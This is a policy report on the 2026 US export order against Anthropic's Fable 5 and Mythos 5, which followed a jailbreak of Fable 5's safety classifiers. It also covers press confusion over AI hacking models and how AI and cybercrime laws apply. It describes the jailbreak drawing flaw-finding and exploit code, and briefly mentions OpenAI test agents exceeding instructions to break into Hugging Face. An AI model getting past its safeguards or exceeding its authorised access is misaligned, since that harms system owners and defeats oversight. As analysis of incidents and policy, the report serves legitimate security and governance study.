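AI companies have reason to sound both powerful, to attract customers and investors, and safe, to reassure regulators. Anthropic gave both impressions of a single model when it presented Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A report that quotes only one description will make the technology sound either more available or more harmless than it is.

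*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, offers some evidence that companies influence coverage. It found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. This doesn't show that the companies misled anyone, since reporters may choose company sources for stories that were going to be positive anyway, but it does support the usual advice to interview someone outside the company.

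The Five Eyes agencies wanted company boards to act, so they wrote that cyber risk can "no longer be treated as a purely technical issue". They left out most technical detail, including which models they meant and what tools or access an attacker would need. This hardly matters to a company director, because the advice to install updates quickly is the same whichever model an attacker uses, but lawmakers need those details to decide which systems to restrict.

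Yu and colleagues found that many penetration testers already rely mainly on general coding agents, so these testers would readily understand that a warning about frontier models includes the tools they use at work. Politicians and general reporters lack that experience and may reasonably assume that a model good at hacking must have been built for it.

### What news studies and polls can show

Nobody appears to have directly measured how often the public or the press confuses general-purpose chatbots with purpose-built hacking models. Researchers have studied news coverage of AI and of hacking, and pollsters have asked people about their fears. This work helps explain why the confusion is plausible, but it can't show how common it is.

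Research on AI coverage gives little support to the idea that journalists simply exaggerate. *Disappointment or hype?* found a mostly cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, which also found less hype than critics had assumed, along with a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". Reports that dangerous models are "months away" fit that theme because they present the models' arrival as certain and their effects as unknown. Coverage can be cautious about AI's benefits and still alarmed about its dangers, so these findings don't contradict how the Five Eyes statement was reported.

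Coverage of AI risks also varies by country and outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that their news media prioritised different risks. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets also differed in their priorities, and used politicised language to report on the risks. Audiences could therefore come away from the same official warning with different concerns.

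Most research on hacking coverage is older. In *Much Ado About Hacking?*, Buse and Meissner analysed 581 articles about cyber threats from news websites in Germany, Britain and the United States because so little was known about this reporting. Morisco examined the word "hacker" in 301 German articles published each January from 2017 to 2020 and found that the press mainly associated it with crime, geopolitical aggression and digital attack. Security professionals also use the word for people who break into systems with permission. If English-speaking readers have similar associations to those in the German press, they will associate "hacking model" with something that criminals or spies built for attacks. Morisco did not study AI, so this is only a plausible extension of the finding.

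Polls show that Americans were worried about AI and hacking well before the Five Eyes warning. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of 1,509 adults were at least somewhat concerned in the summer of 2025, months before Anthropic announced the Claude Code campaign. Only 6% said they were unfamiliar with the subject. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) puts the share who think so at 71%.

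None of these questions covered which kind of AI people had in mind. Someone who fears AI-enabled attacks could be imagining a criminal with ChatGPT, a secret military system or a program acting by itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. That ranking is closer to the agencies' view of the danger than to CNN's headline.

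*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. When asked how a tool like ChatGPT answers a question, 45% thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. People who believe either would expect a chatbot to help with hacking only if somebody had stored hacking instructions in it. A warning about specialised hacking models would make much more sense to them than the idea that a general model could work out a new attack from its knowledge of programming.

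*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while about a third disagreed. Neither answer is clearly wrong, given how people and AI divided the work in the Claude Code campaign.

In the same survey, 48.6% of respondents put the risk of AI to society in the top two of five categories, compared with 40.3% for generative AI, which includes ChatGPT. People may therefore distinguish between kinds of AI, but the difference may have nothing to do with hacking, because the description of AI that respondents read also mentioned self-driving cars, the military and law enforcement. The response labels in the published tables also differ slightly between the two questions.

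Researchers could measure the confusion more directly by giving one group the agencies' own words and another TechRadar's headline, then asking both whether the warning applied to the model inside an ordinary chatbot. If the second group answered "no" more often, the headline would be the likely cause.

Until someone does this, polls on AI policy are hard to interpret. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll that an advocacy group ran less than two weeks before the Five Eyes statement, found that 59% of 1,007 likely voters supported government testing of "the most advanced AI models" for risks such as cyberattacks before release. Given a choice between voluntary and required review, 65% preferred required review. The results show broad support for checking powerful models, but not whether voters had in mind the next version of ChatGPT, a model that only approved security companies could use,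 or both.

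## The US export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the Five Eyes agencies issued their warning on 22 June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for ten days. The US Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials said the bypass gave access to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that weaker models on general sale could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

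### From the release to the end of the controls

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), it had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming, and nobody objected. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was among the companies that tested the new model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

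At about 1 pm on Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. News Times (2026) reports that it threatened criminal and civil penalties and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

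The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused, and that the first call included no details of what was wrong (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

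Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but Monday's talks ended with the controls still in place, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, saying that work on the risks had "yielded significant progress" and allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reports. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

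The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. This makes sense if Commerce cared most about who was using the model, since it could approve a list of organisations but not the general public. On the same day, another AI developer announced it was releasing its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce.

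### What the bypass got from Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a jailbreak could in principle make Fable 5 equivalent to Mythos 5. To do that, it would have to let an ordinary user do work that Mythos 5 can do and other available models can't.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the company gave the same work to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them reproduced it.

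Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. But it also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she adds that the researchers had used open-source code already known to be vulnerable. She considered the results ordinary defensive work.

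More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The second claim is harder to defend, because in the spring Mythos Preview had been far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building browser exploits, though not at breaking into prepared targets.

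More importantly, Anthropic's comparison shows that Fable 5's output for Amazon was unexceptional, but not that the bypass could never have produced more. Simple, already public flaws are a poor test of whether a model would also have helped with difficult, unknown ones. A better test would apply the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 completes and Opus 4.8 fails, but the public accounts of Amazon's research describe no such test.

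Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only requests that Fable's classifiers block as a precaution. This mostly fits the list it published in July of what the classifiers are meant to stop, which puts finding flaws that other models can already find in the low-risk category. The exploit demonstration is harder to place there, because the same list classifies exploit development as high-risk and something Fable 5 should refuse. Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, so an attacker gained little, but the safeguards had apparently let through a kind of help they were supposed to block. Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentioned the minor flaws but not the exploit code.

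According to the published evidence, the bypass got past one safeguard but did not give the public assistant the restricted one's capabilities. Any customer could have got the work it produced from an older model.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the technique does get through, the company says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists other techniques. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

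If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier causes more false alarms for honest programmers but hinders attackers very little, because they can still get the help it blocks from many other models. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

### The government's case

The government has published little of its evidence, so its case has to be pieced together from the letters, posts by Sacks and remarks by officials, most of them anonymous.

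Their descriptions of the bypass vary. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Axios' sources said that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos, and that at least five other companies had called officials. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Anthropic also accepted that the bypass worked, so the dispute was about how much it unlocked.

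The best argument for the order, whatever the details of Amazon's report, is that restricting Mythos 5 but exempting Fable 5 would mean trusting a private company's filters to stop a hostile intelligence service. Anthropic had said for months that the abilities of its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards kept the public from using them in Fable 5. The company had also written that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that the administration restricted both products for this reason, because officials believed users could disable Fable's guardrails and get everything Mythos 5 could do.

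On this view, the same rule should cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they share an underlying model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government before release. The threshold would be based on what the model's weights are capable of, regardless of the product's name or safeguards.

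Officials also wanted time to strengthen the government's own defences. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one says that the model had to stay locked down until this was done, perhaps within weeks. This reason for the order hardly depends on Amazon's particular findings. If a serious jailbreak could appear at any moment, keeping the model offline while agencies repaired their systems would reduce the risk.

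This reasoning does not easily explain what Commerce did. If imperfect safeguards were enough to condemn a model, Fable 5 could never have returned, because its weights had not changed. Commerce let it back after Anthropic added a classifier and promised closer cooperation, so safeguards did matter. A ban on foreign nationals is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the ban would have cut off a British hospital but let American criminals keep using Fable 5. The argument also does not justify taking Mythos 5 away from vetted American defenders with foreign staff, who did not need a jailbreak.

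Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. One accused the company of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had also told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the president's 2 June executive order, which set up voluntary testing of new models. If these accounts are right, the order was partly a response to how Anthropic reacted, and a more cooperative company with the same jailbreak might have avoided it.

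### Scoring the jailbreak

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of four scores.

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
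| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws found, one exploit demonstrated |
| Ease of use in an attack | How little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs once they know the technique | Unclear, though Moussouris's account suggests some manual work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Low if only Amazon had it, higher if five other companies found it too |

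Capability gain matters most because a score of zero for it makes the overall rating CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the bypass is. Anthropic's evidence puts the bypass at CJS-0. If the officials are right that it gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, capability gain and breadth would both score near the maximum, and the overall rating would be at or near the top of the scale.

With a shared scale, the two sides would have known what to test, though the scale would not have made them agree. They could have given the bypassed Fable 5 a set of tasks that other models could not do and counted how many it completed, but the 90-minute deadline left no time for that.

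Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to illustrate how a score falls as other tools improve. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but the same answer today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

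Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals one unknown critical flaw in common software, but they may not lower it. This partly protects against scoring a jailbreak only on the few harmless examples its discoverer tried. Someone must still find out what else the technique can do, and the company that owns the model has an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic also published the draft just after an order that would have been unnecessary under its own scale. Governments are more likely to accept the scores if outsiders such as CAISI assign them.

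### Confusion between the products, and other causes

Some officials and reporters confused the two products. The first Axios report quotes an administration official as saying that a company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, but Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. Jailbreaking Mythos 5 would have mattered much less, because its cybersecurity safeguards were already relaxed for approved users.

Headlines repeated the mistake or left out the public product. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) named only Mythos. The headline of Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, did too, although the article correctly described a bypass of Fable 5. Someone who read only these headlines would have thought that the government had taken a hacking tool from specialists, and would not have known that the public had lost an assistant.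 TechRadar's headline was even less accurate. The order was a letter from the Commerce Department covering both models, but the headline of *'Way out of line'* described an executive order restricting foreign access to Project Glasswing.

The mix-up also blurred a separate allegation about China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos by unknown means. According to Nolan's summary of the same outlet's reporting, the group used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, which would mean it had used Fable 5. The difference matters because a leak through Mythos's vetted partners would need a different remedy from a failure of Fable 5's public safeguards. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order.

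Officials cannot have wholly confused the two products, because Lutnick's letters named them separately and the second letter treated them differently. If the published evidence is a fair guide, their more important mistake was to assume that a partial bypass of Fable 5 amounted to full access to Mythos 5. Knowing that the products share the same weights makes it easier to assume that one jailbreak of Fable 5 would unlock Mythos 5.

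Anthropic's publicity may have encouraged the export order. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe you "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release." Kahn (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* among people who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself.

The order also had causes unrelated to Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations due to get Mythos, many of them overseas. The administration approved the list and then learned of about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied having any. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked, but the dispute damaged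 trust, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

This history would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 and targeted foreigners, both puzzling choices if the order was a response to Amazon's report. But the evidence is second-hand. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that the paper published its anonymously sourced story while Amazon's role in the affair was under scrutiny. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* says the formal order did not mention the Korean company.

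Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the export order was connected to this dispute. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. His reaction shows hostility towards the company but does not establish that hostility caused the order.

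In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick's letter came a day after Jassy's call, however, which suggests that the call at least started the process. The argument over Mythos partners had already made an order more likely, and officials distrusted Anthropic too much to accept its explanation. Confusion between the two products was probably a smaller cause. It made a limited failure in a consumer product sound like the release of a restricted one, which added urgency and made a single order for both seem natural.

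### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

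The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering goods or technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using a country-specific rule to restrict every foreigner in the world.

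A harder problem is what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities.

The weights are the most natural thing to control, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need in order to repair the safeguards.

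The export rules might also cover the model's answers. They define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Most of Fable 5's answers contain no such information, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only as a precaution, on the assumption that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones. The legal argument therefore depends on the disputed question of whether the bypass had made Fable 5 equivalent to Mythos 5.

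The last possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export, which is how Commerce treated it. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. It is doubtful that a chat with a model releases its technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

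Commerce could answer that access to a model is different because a foreign laboratory can use it to distill the model and gradually obtain some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* presents this as the department's likely argument, but points out that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from one. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a compiled program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

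Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the government's authority was at least "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who discussed the letter with Herrera and Nolan, said the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the constitutional protection of free speech, which courts have applied to published computer code.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the legal basis and evidence for the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the ability that worried him was unique to Anthropic's models or shared by other models still in public use. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that no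 existing export category covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after the suit but maintained the claim behind it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Later in July, Ted Lieu, one of the four members who had questioned the order, helped introduce a bill to create a government "kill switch" for AI, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports.

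## What AI laws regulate: the model, its purpose or its use

The Commerce Department cut off public access to Fable 5 using export rules that were not written for chatbots. Other rules do cover hacking tools or powerful AI models, but they use different criteria. Some depend on what a product was designed for, and others on how general a model is and how much computing power was used to train it. The US executive order of June 2026 relies on hacking tests, while ordinary criminal law applies to what a person does. The same model can be covered by one of these rules but not another.

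### Purpose: the controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Members write the agreed controls into their own laws. In December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

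Wassenaar defines intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protections such as a sandbox. It must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this description, but Wassenaar controls the products for generating, delivering or directing them and the technology for developing them, rather than the exploits themselves.

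In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a US version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Security researchers objected that it would make it harder to get flaws fixed. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to write an exploit to prove it, and explaining that exploit to a software maker abroad, or to a foreign colleague in the same office, could have counted as exporting controlled technology. Google expected to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. The researchers also pointed out that penetration testers' tools do the same things as spies' tools, so regulators could not distinguish them by design.

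Commerce dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, was one of the experts in the US delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to break-ins.

The US rule took effect in March 2022 and remains in force. A broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send most of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception excludes many government customers in countries that the US government distrusts. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system "without authorization" from its owner. The control started from a product's design, but whether an exporter needs a licence now depends largely on who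 receives the product and how they intend to use it.

This rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its maker did not specially design it to produce exploits. The rule fits GPT-6 Cyber better, since OpenAI modified it partly for that work. But customers use GPT-6 Cyber over the internet without receiving the software, and Commerce's older opinions on cloud services suggest that this is not an export. The rules also generally exclude software that its maker has published for anyone to download, so they would not normally cover an open-weight model, even one trained for hacking.

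### Generality and computing power: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* says a general-purpose model is one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It applies however the developer sells the model, so it covers the model inside a chatbot and the same model when only approved customers can use it.

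The EU uses the amount of computation in a model's training as a rough measure of both its generality and its risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ calculations as a sign that a language-generating model is general-purpose, though not as an absolute rule. Above 10²⁵, a hundred times as many, the law presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk. A developer can contest this with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

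The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that smaller models may pose such risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model, so the Commission recognises that this software can make a model more dangerous.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act sets no limit on how well a model may hack. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, lists help with large-scale cyberattacks among the risks to assess. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce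 them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

EU law treats changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a model remains the same model after any further training by its original developer, including specialisation. EU law would therefore regard GPT-6 Cyber as a version of GPT-6 Astra, regardless of its name.

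An outsider who changes the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. According to Slaughter and May, the main test is whether the outsider used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission calls this test indicative, so the Commission could in principle look at other evidence.

### Generality and computing power: California and New York

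California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "frontier model", meaning a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶" operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and "designed for generality of output". Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use in training, but Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra almost certainly exceed the threshold.

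The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers of frontier models must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only some hacking. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Expert help to a human attacker counts if the attacker is making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but not if the attacker is hacking.

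The espionage campaign run with Claude Code would probably not have met this definition, since operators approved the break-ins and chose what data to take. The unaided attacks in the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test are closer to what the law describes. California's lawmakers seem to have worried more about models that attack on their own than about models that make criminals more productive, although most attacks recorded so far have been of the second kind.

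New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, with the same computing threshold and revenue figure, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

### Tested capability: the order of 2 June 2026

The US executive order is the only one of these rules that selects models by their hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* orders agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

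This approach avoids the main weakness of a computing threshold, because it can cover a small model with unusual hacking skill and leave out a large model without it. But nobody outside the process can check where its threshold is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term it depends on. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's published criteria. There are plausible reasons for secrecy. A developer that knew the tests could tune a model to stay just below the threshold, and the tests might reveal which attacks the government fears most.

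The public text also doesn't specify which safeguards should be on during the tests, which could decide the result. GPT-6 Astra, for example, built no exploits on ExploitGym until OpenAI relaxed its safeguards. An agency that tested only the public version would measure the safeguards rather than the ability the order covers.

Officials finished the framework around 1 August but have not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. Companies would have to limit their employees' access during the government's review, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

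The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the government's pre-release review framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records. One is the seven-page framework, and 28 are messages sent to AI companies between June and September that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government has therefore been helping to decide who may use these models as well as testing what they can do.

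### How voluntary the order is

The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme works like a licence in practice. Ten days after the order, Commerce imposed the export controls on Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of President Trump, but these events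 support its argument, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product is unlikely to treat such a request as optional.

The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with required disclosure and court review. The scheme would formally be less voluntary, but companies would know the rules and could challenge a decision.

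### Open models and the order

According to Axios, the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Fortune (2026) notes that this seems to exempt the models Washington worries about most, those made by the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some American developers of open models were unhappy because they feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

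A voluntary review would have done little about the Chinese models in any case. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Officials have considered other measures, such as holding American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches and putting the models' developers on a trade blacklist. These could keep the models out of American businesses, but an attacker abroad who had already downloaded one could still use it.

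Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open models. A review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it or add a classifier after release.

### Use: ordinary computer-crime law

Computer-crime law applies regardless of which tool the offender uses. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. It also covers people who send "a program, information, code, or command" to cause damage without permission. Because the crime depends on authorization, a penetration tester can legally use Mythos 5 on a client's network with the client's consent, but a thief who breaks into the same network with a free script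 commits a crime.

The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. It creates no new offence, but it specifically mentions people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

Some countries also punish the supply of hacking tools, under laws that consider the tool's purpose or the supplier's intention. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, covers programs "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" computer crimes, and protects authorised testing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply any program or data intending that it be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be. Either rule could apply to a seller who advertises a WormGPT-style chatbot to criminals, even if the model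 underneath is an ordinary commercial one, because the seller's intention matters more than how the model was trained.

Criminal law is harder to apply when an agent goes beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to have acted intentionally, and in such a case perhaps nobody did, so prosecutors would have no obvious defendant. A court could still consider a negligence claim.

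### Four systems under the same rules

The table applies each rule to four systems. The first two share one large, closed model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. The third is a model with 32 billion weights and extra training for hacking, like the best one in *Cyber-Zero*. The fourth is an open-weight model from which someone other than its developer has removed the refusals.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Public assistant | Same model, safeguards lifted | Small model trained for hacking | Open-weight model, refusals removed |
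|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on intrusion software (in force) | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Possibly covered if private; generally not once published | Generally not covered |
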